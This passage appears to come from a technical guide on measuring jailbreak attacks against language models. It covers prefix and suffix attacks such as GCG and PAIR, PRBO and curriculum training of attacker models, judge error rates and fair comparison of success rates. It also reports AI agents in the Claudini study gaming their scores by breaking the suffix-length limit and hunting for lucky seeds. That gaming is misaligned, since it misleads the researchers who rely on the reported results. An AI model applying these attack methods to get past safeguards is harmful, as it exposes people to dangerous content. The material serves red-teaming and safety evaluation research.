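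To test whether safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers gave the same harmful answers to versions of each model with and without safety training, and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the other version would.

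The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model generates, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The model would then never give the answer unaided, but would always complete it if given the first token.

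This account explains why prefixes and suffixes aimed at an affirmative opening succeed on the same models. Both get the reply past the tokens on which safety training has the most effect. However, the models are from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B's resistance to reasoning prefixes suggests that the effect of some later training extends beyond those tokens.

A model may also retain information about harm that it doesn't act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the model's internal state at those tokens. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart from this state as they grew longer. The state at the reply's latest token gave a much weaker signal. Safety training can therefore have a shallow effect on the output even when the model's internal state distinguishes harmful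 text throughout.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They used 256 recovery examples, each containing a harmful request and a refusal. Half the time, the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers. The table shows the success rate of each attack.

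| Attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefix of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The success rate of prefix attacks fell by more than a factor of ten, but GCG still worked about half as often as before on the first set of requests. The recovery examples had the same form as the prefix attacks, which probably explains some of the difference. A developer who trains on bad prefixes and tests only with prefixes may overestimate how much the model has improved.

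Other training methods can also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its staged method had an average effect of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. Models trained with the staged method also resisted prefixes better.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, applied recovery training to behaviours other than answering harmful requests and tested whether the improvement survives further training. They first trained two kinds of model to misbehave. One cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint to a wrong answer. The other was trained on insecure code and gave harmful advice in reply to a wide range of unrelated questions.

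Their method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), works in four steps:

1. Sample misbehaving replies from the model and store them.
2. Cut these replies off at random points to make prefixes.
3. Have the model continue from the prefixes, and also answer the same prompts from the beginning.
4. Reward good continuations, and update the model only on the tokens it wrote itself.

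Recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues show the model one fixed way to recover. PEARL lets the model try several continuations and reinforces the better ones. The next table gives the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B switched from a right answer to the wrong answer given in the hint. Before any correction, the rate was 70.3%.

| Method | Straight after correction | After 2,000 new examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
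|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuning on recovery examples | 8.4% | 35.4% | – |
| Reinforcement learning without prefixes | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Recovery examples did no better than ordinary fine-tuning here. The gain seems to have come from combining prefixes with reinforcement learning.

The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies 29.5% of the time. PEARL reduced this to 1.0%, reinforcement learning without prefixes to 3.2% and fine-tuning to 3.8%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate was still below 2% with PEARL, but 6.3% with reinforcement learning without prefixes and 14.8% with fine-tuning. Both reinforcement learning methods began with a short round of fine-tuning in these runs. Without that round, the rates before the additional insecure code were 0.13%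 for PEARL and 0.25% without prefixes, so PEARL's advantage on this behaviour is mainly that the correction lasts longer. The advantage remained when He and colleagues gave the version without prefixes as many sampled replies as PEARL, so the extra sampling doesn't explain it.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, PEARL matched fine-tuning after 500 new examples of cheating, but fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's advantage to its training data, which targeted the hints directly. A developer can't produce such data for a behaviour that has no identifiable trigger.

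### From a prefix to the model's unaided behaviour

A response prefix is part of the output, so the model could have written it unaided. The tester can calculate the probability of that and use it to estimate how often the behaviour would occur if the prefix were not supplied. A suffix is part of the input, so the tester cannot use results obtained with one to estimate directly how the model responds to the plain request.

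Of all the replies the model might write to request x, some begin with z and go on to show the behaviour. These are a subset of the replies that show it, so

P(behaviour | x) ≥ P(z | x) · P(behaviour | x, z).

Suppose the model begins its reply with "The murderer is" with a probability of 0.0001, and reveals the ending in 80% of the replies that start this way. Then

P(behaviour | x) ≥ 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008,

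which is at least 80 cases per million samples. If the true rate is 80 per million, a tester who samples whole replies would need 12,500 on average to see the first case, and about 37,400 for a 95% chance of seeing one. With the prefix, one pass through the model gives the first probability exactly, and 100 continuations estimate the second with a standard error of four percentage points.

A prefix's success rate is of little use for this purpose unless its probability is also known. For example, a prefix of eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of one in 100 million. Even if it succeeds 80% of the time, this shows only that the behaviour occurs in at least eight of every billion responses. Prefixes that testers choose for their effectiveness may be sentences the model would hardly ever write.

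The result is a lower bound, and the true rate may be far higher because the behaviour can follow other openings. A tester can add the bounds for several openings as long as none is the beginning of another. If a second opening has a probability of 0.0002 and leads to the behaviour half the time, it adds 100 cases per million, bringing the total to at least 180.

The calculation must use the same template and sampling settings as the service in question. Many services never sample very unlikely tokens. If the prefix contains one, the prefix has zero probability on those services and the bound is uninformative. The behaviour must also have the same definition on both sides of the inequality. If the judge sees the tester's opening and accepts the reply because of it, the tester must apply the same rule to replies the model writes unaided.

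The inequality also holds when z is the start of the model's reasoning and the behaviour is defined by the final answer. The tester doesn't have to sum over every possible chain of thought, because sampling continuations accounts for the different ways the reasoning can develop.

Rates this low can still add up to a high aggregate risk (as Jones and colleagues define it) over many queries. But the bound applies to one request, so forecasting risk for a whole service also requires knowing what users ask.

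### A reward for prompts that haven't worked yet

The same idea can guide the search for natural prompts. When reinforcement learning trains an investigator model against a target that refuses nearly everything, almost every prompt gets a reward of zero, so the rewards don't show which prompts came closest. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed the *propensity bound* (PRBO) as a substitute reward. A summary of Transluce's work on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet given criteria.

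The method samples replies from a proposal, a model or set-up that shows the behaviour readily. Chowdhury and colleagues used the target with a reasoning prefix in one study. Each reply then earns a reward that depends on how well it shows the behaviour and how likely the original target would have been to write it:

R = λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x).

The symbols have the following meanings:

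- x is the investigator's prompt, and y is a reply drawn from the proposal;
- p(y | x) is the probability of that reply under the original target, and q(y | x) is its probability under the proposal;
- S(x, y) is the judge's score, which is higher for replies that show the behaviour more fully;
- λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the score.

Suppose two prompts lead the proposal to reveal the film's ending, with a perfect score of S = 0 and log q = −20 in each case. If log p is −34 with the first prompt and −26 with the second, the rewards are −14 and −6. Training can then favour the second prompt, even though the target has refused both every time so far.

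The average of R is a lower bound on a quantity that describes the original target alone,

A(x) = log Σ p(y | x) exp(λS(x, y)),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, use scores from −100 for a failure to 0 for a perfect reply. The exponential is then 1 for a perfect reply and almost 0 for a failure, as long as λ isn't very small. If every reply were one or the other, A(x) would be very close to the log probability that the target gives a perfect reply. Partly successful replies also count, but for less.

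The derivation starts by multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x):

A(x) ≥ log Σ q(y | x) · [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · exp(λS(x, y)).

This sum covers only replies that the proposal can produce. Leaving out the others can only make it smaller, and if there are none, the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average over replies from q. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

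A(x) ≥ Σ q(y | x) · [λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

The right-hand side is the average of R. The bound is tightest when the proposal produces successful replies in the same proportions as the target does in the rare cases where it succeeds.

The prefix inequality and PRBO are closely related. Let the proposal be the target with a prefix z, and let y include z and everything after it. The target and the proposal then assign the same probabilities to every token after z, so log p − log q is log P(z | x). With the earlier probability of 0.0001, this is −9.2. If every continuation succeeds perfectly, PRBO gives −9.2, which is the log of the 0.0001 given by the prefix inequality.

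If 20% of the continuations fail, however, the two bounds are far apart. With λ = 1.1 and a score of −100 for each failure, the average of R drops by 22 to −31.2, a bound of about three cases in 100 trillion. The prefix inequality still guarantees 80 per million. Testers estimating a rate should therefore use the prefix inequality where possible. PRBO is more convenient for training because every sampled reply provides its own reward and the proposal doesn't have to be a prefix.

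Once the investigator starts to succeed, ordinary replies from the target become informative too. Chowdhury and colleagues later added a combined version that also draws one reply directly from the target. For that reply, p and q are the same, so the reward is λS. The combined reward is the larger of the two rewards, minus log 2. Without the subtraction, choosing the larger of two noisy estimates would bias the result upwards, and it would no longer be a valid lower bound.

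### Starting with an easier target

Burzyński and colleagues propose a different solution, Curriculum of Models (CoM). They train the investigator against a series of versions of the target that refuse progressively more, from one that rarely refuses to the original. Their main set-up uses six versions, and training moves to the next one when the judge gives the latest batch of 64 prompts an average score of at least 60 out of 100. With only three versions, the investigator failed in all three runs after reaching the original model, apparently because the last step was too large.

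The researchers compared CoM with PRBO and with direct training on the original target. They tried to elicit instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives or illegal drugs, and counted a reply as a success only if it met every criterion in a strict rubric. All the final tests used new prompts on the original target as released, with no prefix.

In one experiment, they trained a separate investigator for each behaviour. They chose four hard behaviours for each target, none of which had appeared in about 5,100 attempts by an investigator trained without reinforcement learning. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the four. Each rate is the share of individual prompts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

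| Target model | Direct training | PRBO | CoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0% | 0–10% | 0.4–50% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0.3–34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0–16% | 0% | 26–61% |

CoM had the highest average in all twelve cases, although some of its runs against Gemma never succeeded. PRBO often failed because the investigator refused to write attack prompts, even at the end of training. For one behaviour, Burzyński and colleagues first trained the investigator not to refuse, and one run in three then succeeded. Using four times as many prompts per step didn't help.

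The order changed when they trained one investigator on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others.

| Target model | Direct training | PRBO | CoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

PRBO did best on both targets. On GPT-OSS-120B, even direct training did slightly better than CoM. A likely reason is that a mixed set of behaviours includes easy cases, which an investigator can learn on without help from a modified target. CoM is therefore most useful when a tester cares about one difficult behaviour and has no easier ones to train on.

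The comparison depends on how the researchers set PRBO up. Their proposal was a version of the target that rarely refuses, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues used a reasoning prefix. Their training batches were also smaller than those Chowdhury and colleagues used. PRBO was also very sensitive to its settings. Of 17 combinations tried on one behaviour, one had a success rate of 20%, another had 0.8% and the rest never succeeded. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

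The strict rubric also affected the size of the gap. On one drug-related behaviour with GPT-OSS-120B as the target, 93% of PRBO's attempts and 95% of CoM's met at least one of the six content criteria. Only 0.1% of PRBO's attempts met all six, compared with 81% of CoM's. PRBO's prompts got answers, but the answers lacked detail.

Both methods need more access than a chat service usually gives. PRBO requires the probability that the target assigns to a reply written by another model or set-up, and CoM requires the weights in order to make the modified versions. The researchers put the cost at roughly $50 for each run on a single behaviour and $200 for each joint run.

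## Comparing success rates fairly

A *baseline* is a known method whose success rate a new method has to beat. Testers commonly use GCG or a natural-prompt method such as PAIR. The comparison is fair only if both methods are tested with the same model, requests and judge, and with similar numbers of tries and amounts of computation. Published comparisons often differ on several of these at once, and changing the judge or the number of tries alone can reverse the ranking.

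A tester who uses GCG as the baseline should run it on the target model, choose a target opening that this model would plausibly write, and record how often the model produced it. For a natural-prompt baseline, the tester should start with the plain request and sample as many responses as the new method is allowed attempts.

### What the judge counts as success

Early studies often had software look for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every reply without one as a success. Suppose a tester asks the streaming service's model who the murderer is, and it replies, "Of course! You will never guess the ending." This counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't identify the murderer.

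Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured this error in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Five people rated 1,361 replies from four models, and the researchers compared the median ratings with automated judges' scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusal matching scored replies 0.484 too high on average. It also put the attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5, the attacks it ranked high tended to be ones that people ranked low (rank correlation −0.394).

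Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether a reply refuses, then rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The reply about the ending might get a 1 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness, which become 0 and 0.25, so its score is only 0.125. StrongREJECT's scores were 0.012 too high on average, and its order of the attacks had a correlation of 0.846 with the human order.

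The judge from the benchmark HarmBench did nearly as well, at 0.013 and 0.819, but it counts any clear attempt at the task as a success, even if the code the model writes doesn't work. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) chose this rule in *HarmBench* to separate the effect of safety training from the model's ability. StrongREJECT gives less credit for a vague or unconvincing attempt, so it comes closer to measuring what an attacker would gain.

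An attack that makes a model more willing to answer may also make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with exam questions it had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

The choice of judge can also affect whether suffixes or natural prompts have the higher success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 requests per model, and scored the results in three ways. The rubric in the table uses StrongREJECT's instructions, but with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In PAP, a model rewords the request using persuasion techniques.

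| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| PAP | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Plain request | 13% | 1% | 8% |

PAIR beats GCG under the first two judges and loses to it under the rubric, while PAP does the reverse. Translation falls from first place among the eight attacks to last. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

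The table doesn't establish which attack is best. PAP and PAIR had several replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for PAP and guided PAIR's search, so the rubric's scores aren't independent of those attacks. Nobody checked this version of the rubric against human labels.

### Judges in current use

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges used repeatedly in recent research. HarmBench's judge is a model trained for the task. The other five are procedures for a general-purpose model, and Mu ran them all on the same model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8.

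JADES splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched human ones most often, on 92.3% of one set of 400 replies and 95.2% of a harder set of 330 that contained no outright refusals. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's judge came third. The JADES team compiled the first set, which may have favoured their judge, but JADES also came first on the second set, which another group compiled.

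A judge can agree with people on most replies and still make many errors. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the harder set, in which people had counted 73 successes. Mu's figures imply that the judge counted 85 successes, of which 30 were actually failures, and missed 18 real ones. It would therefore report a success rate of 26%, compared with the 22% that people found. The two rates are close only because the errors partly cancel out, which may not happen with another attack.

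A tester who knows a judge's error rates can work out their effect:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of successes missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of failures accepted.

Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand to estimate both shares. The last column of the table applies the formula to an attack whose true success rate is 50%.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes missed | Measured rate if the true rate is 50% |
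|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4% | 18% | 43% |
| JailbreakBench, on Llama 3 70B | 3% | 42% | 31% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 8% | 52% | 28% |
| Researchers' own prompt, on Llama 3 70B | 10% | 6% | 52% |

The JailbreakBench judge missed 42% of successes here but about 25% in Mu's harder set, where it ran on a newer model. The replies also differed, so the newer model may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester can't assume that a judge's instructions will be as accurate with another model.

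A judge's error rate varies with the target model. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used GPT-4 as the judge and read the replies to check its verdicts. About 20% of the verdicts on Claude 2.1 were false positives, compared with less than 5% on the other models. Ranking the models by uncorrected success rate would have made Claude 2.1 look too vulnerable relative to the others. If a judge guided the search for attacks, a different judge should score the results, or a person should read the replies marked as successes.

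### Which requests and which models

AdvBench, published with GCG in 2023, is still in use, although its 520 requests overlap heavily. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for help with explosives. An attack that works on one of these will probably work on most of the others, so the set provides fewer than 520 independent tests. Many studies, including one by Nguyen and colleagues in October 2026, instead use a subset of 50 without near-duplicates. Other request sets contain questions that nobody could answer from the information given, or that models answer without any attack.

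StrongREJECT's 313 requests avoid these problems because the researchers kept only those that leading models refused and whose answers a person could check. HarmBench has 400 text requests and 110 that include an image. It reserves 100 of these for tuning an attack or a defence and 410 for the final test, so that nobody tunes on the test requests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardised benchmark.

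An attack's average success rate depends on which requests it is tested on. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded considerably more often on requests that included specific background material, such as a profile of the person to deceive. They succeeded less often on requests for copyrighted text, partly because the judge accepted only the actual text, not an attempt at it.

With only 50 requests, small differences between methods could easily be due to chance. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a 90% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Even if all 50 attempts succeed, a true rate of 94% remains plausible.

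Reply length also affects success rates. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests with refusal matching, letting the model write more or fewer tokens changed the rates by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

A ranking of attack methods on one model may not hold on another. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. GCG was the most effective on models that resisted most attacks, such as Llama 2, but every method, including GCG, did badly on at least one model. All the models were vulnerable to at least one method. Success rates differed greatly between model families but did not correlate with model size within a family, across six families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

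### How many tries

If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%. A method that gets 25 tries can therefore look nine times as good as an equally effective one that gets one.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods reversed when they changed how many replies each could generate per request. In their main test on Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a story template, succeeded on 32% with one. When each method had at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not account for the whole drop.

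As with LIAR, real tries are rarely independent or equally likely to succeed on every request. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, PAP succeeds on 46% of requests to Llama-2-7B with one restart and on 92% with ten, whereas applying the formula to the 46% rate would give 99.8% for ten. A tester who wants the rate for one try therefore has to measure it, because the formula can't recover it from the rate for ten.

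Repeating the plain request shows how much of a method's success comes from extra tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, each 100 times, at an ordinary sampling temperature. A single reply to each request had produced no successes under either judge, but with 100 replies, every request got at least one without a refusal phrase, and 50% got at least one that the rubric accepted. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at roughly 42%. Some replies that passed refusal matching were incoherent text containing words from the request.

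Trying several methods also increases the number of tries. When Souly and colleagues took the best of their 37 attacks for each request, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three safety-trained models, although most of the attacks did poorly individually. This is a reasonable way to test a model, since an attacker can also try them all. But a comparison between methods is fair only if each one gets the same number of tries.

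### A published comparison: 100% against 56%

Li and colleagues report that their investigator model succeeded on 100% of harmful requests and GCG on 56%. (Another table in the paper gives 98% for the investigator, a difference of one request.) They took the GCG figure from Zou and colleagues' original paper, whose evaluation differed extensively from theirs, and they warn in a note under their table that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

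| | GCG | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Requests | 100 from AdvBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Standard for success | Any reasonable attempt by the model | GPT-4's verdict, with known false positives |
| Candidates per request | 256,000 strings | 25 prompts |
| Preparation | None | Training on 5,000 related examples |

The researchers selected the one prompt of the 25 that gave the target opening the highest probability, rather than having a judge score each prompt separately. If each prompt had a 10% chance of success, this selection could reach 93% only if it always picked a successful prompt when there was one. GCG also selects by the probability of the opening, but from far more candidates. The number of candidates therefore doesn't favour the investigator, although most of the investigator's search had already happened during training.

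Li and colleagues also used a better training reward, which included a judge's verdict on whether the replies were harmful, whereas GCG optimised only for an affirmative opening. Some of the gap may come from this difference in objective rather than from the prompts' readability.

Running GCG on Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 could raise or lower its success rate. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 10% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Jeong and colleagues found rates of 52% and 56%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues raised GCG's rate on Llama 3.1 from 16.5% to 61% by choosing better response openings for it to target.

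Zou and colleagues also report a GCG figure that suits the comparison better. Their universal suffix, like an investigator, is trained in advance and then applied to new requests, and it succeeded on 84% of held-out requests to Llama-2. The table in Li and colleagues' paper also gives 100% for Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, which optimises a suffix, so the table is not evidence that natural prompts are more effective than suffixes in general.

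A fair rerun would test each method on the same version of the same model, with the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings. It would use the same requests for each method, none of which had appeared in the investigator's training data. The same judge would score the same number of replies from each method. GCG should use the target opening that works best on this model.

The rerun would also have to account for the time spent training the investigator. If training takes processor time T, finding a prompt with the investigator takes c and a GCG search takes g, then the investigator uses less time overall once the number of requests exceeds T / (g − c). Suppose training takes 100 hours on one processor, each GCG search takes 20 minutes, and sampling and ranking 25 prompts takes one minute. The investigator would then use less total time at 316 requests or more. For a test with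 50 requests, GCG would use less total time, even though it takes 20 times as long per request.

### Equal rules for computation, fluency and access

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks under the same rules and counted the arithmetic operations each one used. Every target model had a system prompt telling it to be safe, and every attack had to pass the filter for rare pairs of tokens. The researchers adapted each attack to the filter so that none would fail merely because its designers hadn't planned for one. The table shows the average success rate on 300 HarmBench requests across ten models.

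| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

BEAST extends the request with tokens that have a high probability under a language model. The filter had little or no effect on the success rates of BEAST and the other attacks designed to produce fluent text, but without the filter their rates were so far below those of GCG and random search that they remained lower with it.

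The gap between random search and GCG is much larger than the gap between GCG and PAIR, so whether the prompt is readable explains little of the ranking. The random search method from Andriushchenko and colleagues combines both kinds of prompt by placing the request in a template written in ordinary language and adding a 25-token suffix. At each step, it changes a few neighbouring suffix tokens at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its response with a word such as "Sure". The template alone never worked on Llama-2-7B but always worked on GPT-3.5.

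The five attacks had different computing budgets because each kept its own stopping rule. The researchers therefore plotted success against the number of operations used, which lets readers compare the attacks at any budget that all of them reached. Random search had the highest success rate for the computation it used.

Success rates also depend on how strict the filter is. With a filter that let through 99.9% of real text, random search on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 62% of 50 requests. With a stricter filter that let through only 95%, it succeeded on roughly 25% of the same requests at most. But a strict filter also blocks ordinary users. Even the lenient version rejected 29% of requests in German and 69% in Finnish, because the text used to build it was mostly English.

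A defence can look stronger than it is when the attack has a limited compute budget. Boreiko and colleagues replaced their filter with one that uses Llama-2-7B's own perplexity. Random search still succeeded on 62% of requests, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation. With a smaller budget, the second filter would have appeared to block attacks that only needed more computation to succeed.

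PAIR's poor result contrasts with Souly and colleagues' ranking, in which PAIR and PAP were the most effective of 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B. GCG suffixes worked there on GPT-3.5 but not on the other two. Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG on the models it was attacking, but Souly and colleagues couldn't do this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o because OpenAI hasn't released their weights. The suffixes used on those two models must have come from searches on other models, while PAIR could revise its prompts using the target's own replies.

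GCG needs the target model's weights, random search needs its output token probabilities, and PAIR needs only its replies. Comparing them on an open model shows which works best with full access, but not which works best for someone who can only send messages to a chat service. Some attacks also depend on special features of a service. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on several Claude models with a response prefix, which only some providers allow.

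### Whether default GCG is too weak a baseline

Gradient search can now perform much better than the 2023 version of GCG. *Claudini* (2026) tested how much further suffix methods could be improved by giving AI agents the code and results of 33 existing methods and asking them to write better ones. The agents wrote search algorithms rather than attack strings, and each algorithm had a fixed amount of computation and suffix length.

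One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies whether a message breaks a safety policy. The suffix had to make the model label a harmful request as safe without reasoning first. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. I-GCG, the best existing method, succeeded on 47.5%. The best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

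In another experiment, the agents had to make models produce random sequences of ten tokens. Random targets test the optimiser alone, because no phrasing makes them natural. The table shows the average loss on Qwen2.5-7B, for targets the agents had worked with and for new ones. The researchers gave Optuna, a standard program for tuning a method's settings, 100 trials on each of 25 existing methods.

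| Method | Loss on development targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Best existing method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best algorithm from Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Tuning alone cut the loss on new targets by more than a third. If a new method beats an old one run with default settings, tuning may therefore explain the difference. *Claudini* urges researchers proposing an attack either to compare it with baselines that agents have tuned in this way or to tune their own method the same way.

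The improvement carried over to a different task. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to ignore *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in text that the model is supposed to process as data. The algorithms from the random-token experiment made it print a specified word in 100% of 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. The researchers had not developed these algorithms on this model or task, but each attack still optimised its suffix on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

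Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings, and its best loss was 6.03.

The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the search. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started each attack from the previous best suffix. GPT-5.5 put the target itself into the starting string, which was possible because the suffix was longer than the target. The researchers excluded this version from the main comparison. Claude's changes greatly reduced the loss on the request it was working on but did not help on held-out ones. The existing methods showed a similar gap. TAO, for example, had a loss of 0.01 on the development request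 but succeeded on only 30% of the others.

Default GCG is therefore too weak to support a claim that suffix search can't break a model, or that natural prompts beat suffixes in general. It is still a useful common reference point if the tester also runs a stronger version. *Claudini* compared suffix methods only with one another, so it doesn't show how the best of them would compare with an investigator model given the same budget.

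### Attacks tuned to the target

Testing a model with a fixed attack measures how well it resists that attack, which its developer may have trained it to resist. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG and reduced GCG's success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and other attacks that differ from GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues later noticed that R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts containing an example of the unwanted behaviour. They built a template around such an example, added random search and succeeded on all 50 of their requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 94 percentage points.

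In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against harmful requests and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little compute. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers used gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a model rewrites prompts, and human testers. They checked the successes by hand in case an attack had caused the judge to count a failure as a success.

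On a selected subset of the tests, human testers together found a successful attack in every case, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. But the human result combines the attempts of more than 500 people, so it doesn't show that one person would beat one run of the search.

Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly with text. *Claudini* gives some reason to revise that judgement, at least for testers who have the model's weights and the resources to tune the search.

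Tuning an attack makes it a better test of a model, but it makes comparisons between methods less fair unless every method gets the same effort. If a researcher spends weeks adapting a new attack and an afternoon running GCG, the difference between the two success rates will partly reflect the difference in effort.

### What to report

A report that compares success rates should state:

- the exact model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the maximum length of its replies;
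- the requests, how the researchers chose them, and whether any method trained or tuned on them;
- the definition of success, the judge's instructions and underlying model, and its error rates on human-labelled replies from each kind of attack;
- how many prompts each method tried per request, how many replies the judge saw, and what made the search stop;
- the success rate of the plain request with the same number of tries;
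- the computation each method used, with training and tuning listed separately from the cost per request;
- the access each method needed, such as weights, token probabilities or control over the start of the reply;
- how much effort went into adapting each method to the target;
- which figures come from other papers, and how the conditions there differed;
- the margin of error, and how much the results varied between complete runs.

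## Testing whether a prompt works on other models

Outsiders can't run GCG on closed models such as GPT-4o, so any success rate they report for a GCG suffix on these models measures transfer. The rate depends on the models used to optimise the suffix as well as on the model under test.

### Freezing the prompt before the test

A transfer test has four steps:

1. Optimise a prompt on one or more *source models*, which are open models whose weights the tester has.
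2. Freeze the prompt, so that nothing in it changes from then on.
3. Try it on a target model and on requests that played no part in the search.
4. Send the plain requests to the same target, with the same judge and number of tries, and compare the rates.

GCG can use several source models at once by adding up the losses over models as well as over requests. This is simplest if the models use the same tokenizer, because their gradients then refer to the same vocabulary and the algorithm can add them. The target model doesn't have to share that vocabulary, since it receives the finished suffix as ordinary text.

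A tester who tries 20 frozen suffixes on the target model and reports only the best one has run a small search on that model. The tester should choose one suffix beforehand or count all 20 as tries.

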